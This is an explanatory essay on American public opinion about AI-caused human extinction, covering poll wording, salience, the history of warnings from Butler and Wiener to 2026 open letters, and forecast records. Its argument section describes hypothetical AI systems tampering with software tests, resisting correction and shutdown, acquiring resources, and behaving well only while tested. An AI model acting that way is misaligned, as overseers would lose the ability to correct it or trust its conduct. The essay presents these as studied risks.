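# Fear of human extinction from AI: public opinion, policy attention and why the question stays open

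## What the question is and how concern is measured

Fear of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people will build machines more capable than themselves, lose control of them, and die out as a result. Writers and scientists have voiced versions of it for more than a century. By 2026 most Americans shared it to some degree, at least when a pollster raised the subject. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

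The polling company Gallup gets a very different number when it regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. The running table in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that in September 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", while 30% named the government or poor leadership. The technology category is broader than AI, so some of that 1% may have meant something else, and a person who answered "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment instead. Even so, the share who volunteered a fear of extinction must have been tiny.

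Both numbers can be right. They measure different things, and neither one bears on whether the danger is real.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, loss of control, misuse

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies from a given cause. A plague that killed 99% of the world's population would not count as extinction, because about 80 million people would survive.

Existential risk is a wider term, covering the chance of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describe three forms it could take with AI: advanced systems could permanently disempower humanity, a totalitarian regime could become impossible to remove, or everyone could die. Below this level they place catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more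 but allow an eventual recovery, as after the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic. A society that survives a catastrophe can work out what went wrong and prepare better for the next one. Because this is impossible after an existential catastrophe, Grey and Segerie conclude that only precautions taken beforehand are useful.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that act against their interests. It need not lead to extinction, since people could live on for centuries afterwards, well or badly. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, if a group used AI that was still under human control to design a pathogen that nobody survived. This would be misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm and the system may work exactly as designed. Grey and Segerie add a category of systemic risks, where nobody intends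 harm and no single system misbehaves, but jobs, judgement and political power gradually shift away from most people as AI spreads through the economy. They warn that the categories overlap and that most real cases would mix them.

Someone who tells an interviewer that AI threatens human survival may have any of several dangers in mind. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked in a follow-up question which worried respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. A headline about the "threat to human survival" covers both groups.

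The verb in the question also matters. People can be concerned that something *could* happen while thinking it improbable, and a 5% chance of everyone dying is a good reason for concern. The 73% figure is therefore not the share of Americans who expect AI to wipe them out. Pollsters who ask how likely extinction is get much lower figures. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* uses a third wording, whether people are concerned about AI causing "the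 end of humanity". The polls also differ in sample and date, so wording may not explain all of the difference between their results.

Worry about AI in general is also different from worry about extinction. The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll listed several dangers separately, and of the results that The Pulse of NH reports, extinction drew the smallest share of "high risk" answers. AI hacking into secure computer systems drew 73%, the elimination of many jobs 65%, and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI 62%. Nearly twice as many Americans rated this last danger a high risk as rated extinction one. It is close to what Grey and Segerie call enfeeblement, a slow dependence on machines for thinking that people used to do themselves. Chapman University's survey of American fears has a similar pattern, with two AI fears that need not involve any deaths ranked near the top.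 Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI "harming the political process" ranked third in the whole survey and AI "hurting the economy" seventh.

### The argument for extinction

The argument that AI researchers and philosophers debate most often concerns loss of control over AI. In this argument, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual work. A "goal" is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and the word does not imply feelings or consciousness. In its simplest form, the argument has five steps.

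1. Developers build AI systems, perhaps superintelligent ones, that plan and act in the world more effectively than people do.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people want. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it line by line. They train it, which means adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until its outputs score well, and a system can score well for the wrong reasons. One that earns its score by passing software tests, for instance, might learn to tamper with the tests. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming: the behaviour satisfies the letter of the instruction and defeats its purpose.
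3. The systems acquire resources and resist correction. Malice plays no part in this step. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and a system that somebody has switched off or retrained will not reach the goal it had before.
4. People fail to stop them. A system might behave well for as long as its developers are testing it and differently once it has the means to succeed, a possibility that Grey and Segerie discuss as the "treacherous turn". Rivalry between companies or countries might also keep people from halting a system that they already distrust.
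5. Everyone dies, either because people stand in the way of what the systems are doing or because the systems put to other uses the land, energy and air that people need.

Someone who accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth expects a permanent loss of control, which is an existential catastrophe, but not extinction.

Because the steps form a chain, the probability of the whole is a product, in which each factor is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened:

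P(extinction by this route) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1–2) × P(4, given 1–3) × P(5, given 1–4)

A hypothetical person who gives each of the five steps a 90% chance arrives at 59% overall. At 50% a step the result is about 3%, and at 30% it is about 0.2%. The 90% and 30% estimates differ by a factor of three on each step, but their results differ by a factor of more than two hundred. The formula covers only one route to extinction. A full estimate would also have to include misuse and slow systemic decline, which could end in extinction too. Critics dispute all five steps, and some dispute that the chain is the right way to set up the problem.

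### Concern and salience

Prompted concern is worry that a respondent reports when the survey names the danger. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, and it shows in unprompted mentions, rankings and votes. The Quinnipiac figure measures prompted concern, while the Gallup figure measures salience through an open-ended question, which respondents answer in their own words.

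A respondent who is asked how concerned they are about AI can answer "somewhat" and still say they are very concerned about rent, war and the schools. An open-ended question lists no subjects, so respondents have to think of one themselves, and they usually name something that has been on their mind lately. Gallup's question leaves room for only one or two problems per person (the September answers add up to 133%). Some pollsters use a format in between, giving people a list and limiting how many items they may choose.

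Much of the drop from 73% to 1% comes from this change of format, which would lower the figure for almost any issue. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) is a useful check because Pew interviewed people within weeks of Gallup's September poll and named each topic for them.

| Topic | "Very concerned" when Pew names it | Nearest category in Gallup's open question, September 2026 |
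|---|---|---|
| Price of food and consumer goods | 73% | 13% (high cost of living, inflation) |
| Price of gas and energy | 74% | 4% (fuel and oil prices) |
| Cost of healthcare | 69% | 3% (healthcare) |
| Role of AI in the economy | 50% | 1% (advancement of computers and technology) |

Nobody would conclude from the third row that Americans are relaxed about their medical bills. A low score in an open question is the normal fate of a real worry. AI still does worse than the others, with a larger proportional fall from a lower starting point, so the format cannot explain everything. (The categories match only loosely, and Pew's item is about the economy, not survival.)

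Two separate surveys also leave open whether the people worried about extinction from AI are the same people who name other problems. The poll that Jain describes put both questions to one sample of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, and it found that they mostly are. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Jain's title describes these voters as people who "don't care", which goes further than the data, because a person can care a good deal about an issue and still rank two others higher.

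People might rank human extinction below the price of petrol partly because they judge national problems from their own lives. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries and areas, found that day-to-day experience and perceptions shape the concerns people name more strongly than external indicators do. US government debt is a parallel case. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reports a survey in which voters picked three issues from a list of 21; 46% picked inflation and 13% picked the national debt and government spending, in a year when the government paid more in net interest than it spent on defence. Karlyn Bowman, who has studied public opinion since the 1970s, told Rowland that everybody feels a price rise, while debt is abstract and people do not think about it in their daily lives. Human extinction from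 AI is more abstract still, since nobody has yet experienced any part of it.

Timing probably contributes to the gap between the figures too. Gallup (2026) asks for the most important problem facing the country today, while Quinnipiac asked about future systems. A respondent who expects the danger in twenty years could express concern to Quinnipiac and still name a different problem to Gallup.

Events can close such a gap within weeks. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026), 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but fewer than 1% did in August 2026. A finding of low salience therefore applies only to the month it was measured, and a serious accident with AI could change it. Nobody would be left to become concerned after extinction, so if salience depends on experience, only smaller disasters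 could raise it.

Policy salience is how much attention governments and legislatures give an issue, as shown by hearings, bills, laws and spending. It often differs from public salience. Inflation led Rowland's list, yet analysts told him that neither party had offered a detailed plan to deal with it. Almost no one now names terrorism in response to Gallup's question, but the United States still has the Department of Homeland Security that Congress created after 2001. So neither the 1% figure nor the 73% figure alone shows how much governments are doing about AI.

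### What each kind of evidence can show

Old essays, speeches and open letters show who warned of what and when, but not how many people agreed. Polls measure how many people accept a given statement on given days, though they reveal little about how firmly people hold it or what they take it to mean. Rankings and open-ended questions show how much the worry matters to people compared with other worries, but someone who ranks it low may still fully believe in the danger. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages or questions can show that a message *causes* concern to rise or fall, usually over a short period and in an artificial setting. Laws and budgets record what officials acted on, but their motives are harder to determine, since a legislator could support a rule against AI-designed pathogens without ever having considered loss of control. Expert forecasts address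 the danger itself more directly. Many take the form of a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often without a date or a definition. However, no forecaster has a track record on extinction, and even superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, earned that record on short-range questions. In studies of disagreement, researchers bring together people with opposed forecasts and look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. These studies can explain why two well-informed people's forecasts differ a hundredfold without establishing which forecast is right.

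## The record of warnings, 1863 to 2026

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler wrote it under the name Cellarius. He was a young Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep and had recently read *On the Origin of Species*, and he applied Darwin's theory to watches and steam engines. Butler wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people acted on them as natural selection acts on living things. He thought each generation of machines gained more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect is to people, and he concluded that humans were building their own successor.

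Butler expected people to lose control to machines, but not to be killed or go extinct. They would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before, because machines would need human hands for repairs and for building new machines until they could reproduce by themselves. Butler found that hard to imagine, although he noticed that machines already helped to make other machines. He set no date and called the outcome "simply a question of time". He proposed destroying every machine immediately, and argued that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

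*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators still disagree over whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Two years later he wrote to The Press again to answer his own letter, describing machines as extra limbs that had improved the human race. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he worried again, this time that machines lived on people as parasites and that human bodies would waste away from lack of use. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot took the idea as far as extinction. A narrator in her last book imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves, put first the unskilled and then the most gifted people out of work, and finally have the planet to themselves, with no consciousness left on it. Butler thought she had "cribbed" the idea from him.

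His scenario passed into computer science through Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that machines could learn from experience, that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He proposed no countermeasure there, but in another BBC talk that year he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. He also said in that talk that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

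### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and felt a duty to speak about its dangers. In his autobiography, he resolved to move from secrecy to "a position of the greatest publicity" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017).

At first he mainly feared that other people would misuse the new machines. According to *The history of digital ethics* (2025), he wrote in 1950 that the machines were "helpless by themselves" but that some group might use them to control everyone else. Two years later, in a paper that Samuel (1981) reviewed, he still saw no independent will in machines and described their dangers as "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

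By December 1959 Wiener had changed his mind. That month he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago, and *Science* printed a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) argued against the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain open to human correction. His main example was a computer program that played checkers.

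A simple program of this kind gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews the record of earlier games, calculates which weights would have best matched the winning ones, and continues with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener wrote, such programs could clearly beat their programmers. They used tactics nobody had foreseen, and he concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control of them.

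Speed made this dangerous. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a driver who sees the wall after the car has hit it. People might eventually understand everything a machine had done, but only long after it had finished. He used a disease to explain why an off switch would not be enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles and motor nerves but gets no information about where his limbs are, so he falls over. Someone beside a fast machine could likewise have the power to stop it but "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

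In Wiener's examples, a machine can cause disaster without having desires of its own. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsold bottles. In another, a military machine learns from war games, because there have been too few real wars to train it and enough of them would have wiped out humanity first. If the scoring of the games differs from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. Wiener described what researchers now call the alignment problem when he wrote that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better make sure that its purpose is the one they desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

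He also doubted that greater intelligence would make machines more obedient. A Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, he argued, must often have ended up running the household. He asked his fellow scientists only to imagine the consequences and to stop assuming that the faster they rushed to use new powers, the better.

Newspapers took Wiener seriously. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, which has little sympathy for him, describes coverage that presented him as a better-educated Butler. The scientific reply came four months later, also in *Science*, from Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel, who had written the company's famous checkers program, was not alarmed by the kind of machine that worried Wiener.

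In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's own rules. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

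Samuel had a good case that the machine's behaviour came from its programmer. He had written the learning rule, and the program's weights all followed from that rule and the games it had played. But he could not have predicted the weights, and the program beat him. Wiener could accept that everything came from the programmer and still say that the programmer had lost control, because the bottle factory also does exactly what its owner told it to. Samuel seems to have conceded more than he intended when he wrote of subsidiary intentions. These are goals that a machine pursues because they help with the goal somebody gave it, and the later argument that AI could cause human extinction relies on them to explain why AI systems would acquire resources and resist correction.

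Burck (1964) interviewed or quoted most of the leading figures in the young field for *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long report in Fortune magazine. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were untroubled by the choice between magic and the illusion of will. They said cheerfully that a person is no more and no less determined than a computer, since genes do the first programming and experience does the rest. They expected programs eventually to do practically everything a brain can do.

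Samuel had meanwhile hardened his position. AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", according to the abstract to Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*. He told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence, or at least more understanding, than the machine will end up with. People would therefore remain superior to machines even when one machine programmed another or designed a more powerful successor, because someone would first have to show it how.

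Samuel acknowledged an apparent exception: somebody might build a machine as complex as the brain, in which successful responses strengthened the connections between artificial neurons, and it might act independently of people. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built a small one, the Perceptron, that learned to recognise letters. Samuel thought a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known about how the brain is wired. Burck added that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, though the prices and quantities he printed come to roughly $10 billion. Today's large AI systems are not copies of the brain, but they descend from Rosenblatt's work. Their developers train them, and do not need to understand the result for it to perform well. Samuel's confidence rested on the premise that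 understanding must come before capability, which has therefore turned out to be false for the systems that matter most. This does not mean that those systems will have harmful purposes.

Burck also reported a warning in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would respond so quickly that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge anything. Burck reassured readers that experts were already studying the problem of speed, that the existence of warnings suggested people would heed them, and that a company that handed over its judgement to a machine would soon lose to smarter competitors. Later writers argued instead that competition is why nobody will dare to slow down.

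Wiener repeated his warning in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview shortly before he died in 1964. He agreed that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people failed to take a realistic attitude, and he blamed intellectual laziness. Samuel last replied in 1981, in comments for the editor of Wiener's papers, where he wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" and of fears that had proved "largely unjustified". He also admitted that computers had gone far beyond what Wiener expected in 1952, and supposed that these advances would have made Wiener more frightened. Twenty years of progress had changed neither position, since Samuel could cite the lack of a catastrophe, while a follower of Wiener could cite the faster machines.

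### The intelligence explosion

Samuel had treated a machine that designs a better machine as one more job for a programmer. The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, expected it to start a runaway process. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

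Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he wanted it built soon. He opened his paper by stating that the survival of man depended on its early construction. By 1998 he had changed his mind. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) describes a note from that year in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction".

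Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed the intelligence explosion at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered physical extinction one possible outcome. He doubted that anyone could prevent the event, because every government, army and company would see an advantage in each step towards it, and anyone who banned the work would only ensure that somebody else did it first.

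In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves and, unlike a bomb, multiply out of control. He asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that he had extrapolated the technology without considering how society's laws, markets and institutions change along with it. Joy's article led to a long public debate but no moratorium.

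### From a research programme to an open letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to bring about superintelligence. He later came to think that superintelligence would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes, he warned readers against imagining an AI as a kind of person. He wrote that it need not love or hate anyone, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He gave no date, and asked for technical research on how to build a friendly system.

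The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length that year. Hanson doubted that one project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, and expected progress to spread through many firms, as it had in earlier economic revolutions. Yudkowsky's readers gathered on LessWrong, a forum he started in 2009. One of them later reread Wiener's 1960 article and, in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, reported being "struck by the strong overlap" with the forum's discussions.

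The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger public with *Superintelligence* (2014). He separated two claims that earlier writers had combined. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, which turned Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions into a theory. Bostrom gave no firm date for superintelligence and called for work on the control problem before anyone built it.

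In December of that year the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued, as Good had, that a machine would redesign itself ever faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he believed people would remain in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

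The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in January 2015 after a conference in Puerto Rico. Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and many academic researchers signed it. The letter did not mention extinction. The signatories called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that the systems "must do what we want them to do". Few people in the field had reason to object to this, and Musk gave $10 million for the research. Some researchers still thought it premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

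### The mass statements

For eight years, people who warned about AI had mainly asked for research. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, in which it asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive. Yudkowsky refused to sign, writing in *Time* that six months was far too little and that he wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter focused on hypothetical minds and neglected the workers and minorities whom existing systems already harmed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and in July Musk introduced his own AI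 company, xAI.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement intended as the minimum that people worried about AI could agree on. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no mechanism, date or remedy, and pollsters soon borrowed its wording. The signatories attracted more attention than the text. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the companies building the most capable systems, also signed. Some critics called the executives' signatures marketing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign and dismissed such predictions of doom.

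*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in autumn 2025, was much more specific. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who by then led the renamed Singularity Institute, argued that superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everybody. They wrote that developers grow these systems by training and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They wanted an international treaty to stop the work, with force used if necessary against data centres that defied it. They did not name a year because they thought the outcome was easier to predict than the steps leading to it. The book became a bestseller. The philosopher William MacAskill, who shares the concern about AI, objected that the case relied too heavily on a sudden jump in capability.

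In October the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people with little else in common, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies had called preventing extinction a priority in 2023, but they did not sign this call to ban what their companies were trying to build.

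Employees of AI companies followed in July 2026 with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Good had described this loop, and Amodei was now reporting it as the head of a company where it was under way. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for other companies. Altman promised to match it, and Musk posted that "Dario is right".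 But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his own company's delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The mechanism had changed little since 1960. In nearly every version, people make something more capable than themselves, its aims differ from theirs, and they notice or act too late. The speakers did change, but by less than it may seem. Butler was an outsider, but Turing, Wiener and Good were among the leading scientists of their day. The newcomers of 2023 had the authority to slow the work down and commercial reasons not to. Their warnings deserve some weight because they know the systems well. But the step Amodei took on his own in September was to admit evaluators, and he left slowing down to an agreement with his competitors, much as Vinge would have predicted.

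### The dates

The few warnings that included a date can be compared with the forecasts that optimists and sceptics made at the same time.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 40 years later |
| Friends of Wiener, 1960 | Master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | Correct |
| Samuel, 1964 | Business people will discuss problems with computers almost as with employees in 20 years or so | It took nearly 60 |
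| Marvin Minsky of MIT, 1964 | Reasonable conversation with a computer in perhaps 10 years | It took nearly 60 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and a surprise if the event comes after 2030 | The 30 years ended in 2023 with people still in charge |

Wiener, who was not a chess expert, had declined to endorse his friends' figure. An annotator of Wiener's article counts roughly 23 years until a program reached that level, so the estimate was narrowly correct. Simon told Burck in 1964, three years before his forecast's deadline, that he stood by it. Samuel was cautious about machine minds in general, but his forecast about conversation was nearly 40 years too early. Minsky's forecast was nearly 50 years too early, though he had also said that it might never come true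 if researchers loafed.

The dates in the table are all for what machines would be able to do, and none is for human extinction. The misses therefore show poor judgment of timing, but they are weak evidence about what a superhuman machine would do once it existed. Wiener gave a conditional warning about what would follow if machines grew far more capable while people stayed careless. Freethink concludes that his prophecies "didn't come true", but a conditional warning fails only when its condition is met and no disaster follows. His warning can't be refuted while machines fall short of that condition, which is a fair reason for sceptics to find it unsatisfying. Vinge did set a latest date for superhuman machines, and it is now a little over four years away.

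## Opinion polls on whether AI could end humanity

In polls since 2023, the share of Americans who appear worried that AI might wipe out humanity has ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters, mostly because pollsters have asked the question in different ways.

One method is to state a claim and ask whether people agree. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos did this in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and 61% agreed. News reports described the claim differently. BusinessWorld wrote that respondents believed AI "poses risks to humanity", while De Gent (2023), in *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds*, wrote that they thought it could threaten civilization. A threat to civilization is more serious than a risk to humanity may be, but neither necessarily means extinction.

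Many pollsters ask how concerned people are, but the threats they describe differ. YouGov asked online in April 2023 about AI causing the end of the human race, and Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September 2026 about future systems that could threaten human survival. Fox News asked voters about AI taking control of humans, which could happen without any deaths. CBS News asked in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which could mean a few people or everyone.

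Other pollsters ask how likely or how large the danger is. YouGov asked about likelihood in an October 2025 survey for Yahoo, described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). The voter poll that Jain presented also included a question about likelihood. Politico asked about the size of the risk, as The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos did the same in the October poll covered by The Pulse of NH.

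In the table, quotation marks show the pollster's own words. The other questions follow the published reports.

| Poll and dates | US sample | Question | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 (BusinessWorld, De Gent) | 4,415 adults, online | AI poses risks to humanity | Agree, disagree, unsure | 61%, 22%, 17% |
| YouGov, early April 2023 | 20,810 adults, online | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very, somewhat concerned | 19%, 27% |
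| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens, online | Nearly the same, put only to people who did not call it impossible | Very, somewhat concerned | 18%, 28% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 (Android Central) | 1,770 adults, online | "AI will destroy humanity" | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| Fox News, 28 February–2 March 2026 | 1,004 registered voters, mostly by telephone | AI will eventually take control of humans | Extremely or very concerned; not very or not at all | 52%; 47% |
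| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant, moderate | 17%, 20%, 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults, online | AI models will act on their own to harm people | Worried | Most |
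| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very, somewhat, not so, not at all concerned | 38%, 35%, 14%, 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 2,545 adults, randomly recruited panel | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |

YouGov in 2023 and Quinnipiac in 2026 asked different questions, so the gap between their results, 46% and 73%, doesn't establish that fear has soared. YouGov asked whether AI *will cause* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* survival, which is much easier to accept.

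### Three headlines from one poll

The Politico poll's headline figure depends on which answers a reporter counts. Public First, a London research firm, interviewed 2,064 American adults online, starting the day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his call to slow AI development. It found that 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A reporter could therefore write that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate risk.

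Politico used the largest number. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Express Tribune rounded this up to about two-thirds. The technology site Futurism reported the result under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), but none of the published answers measures terror. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 citizens tick as many feelings about advances in AI as they liked, 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

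News reports usually give a margin of error, here 2.2 points, which readers may take as a measure of how far to trust the number. It covers only the luck of the draw, meaning how far a random sample of this size would typically stray from the whole population. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Before weighting, a sample of 2,064 gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 17% figure, 2.1 points for both 37% and 63%, and at most 2.2 points, for a figure of 50%. Weighting the sample to resemble the population makes the true margins somewhat larger. Moving the cut-off from "almost certain" to "moderate" changes the headline figure by 46 points, more than twenty times the 2.2-point margin.

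"Moderate risk" is also vague. One person might use it for a 30% chance and another for 2%, because even 2% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake. "One day" sets no time limit either. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. Politico's 63% could therefore include people worried about 2900 as well as people worried about 2030.

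The size of the partisan gap also depends on the cut-off. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks the answers down by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17% called destruction almost certain. Adding those who saw a significant risk raises the figures to 34% for Trump's voters and 43% for Harris's. At the lowest cut-off, the figures are 60% and 70%, according to The Express Tribune.

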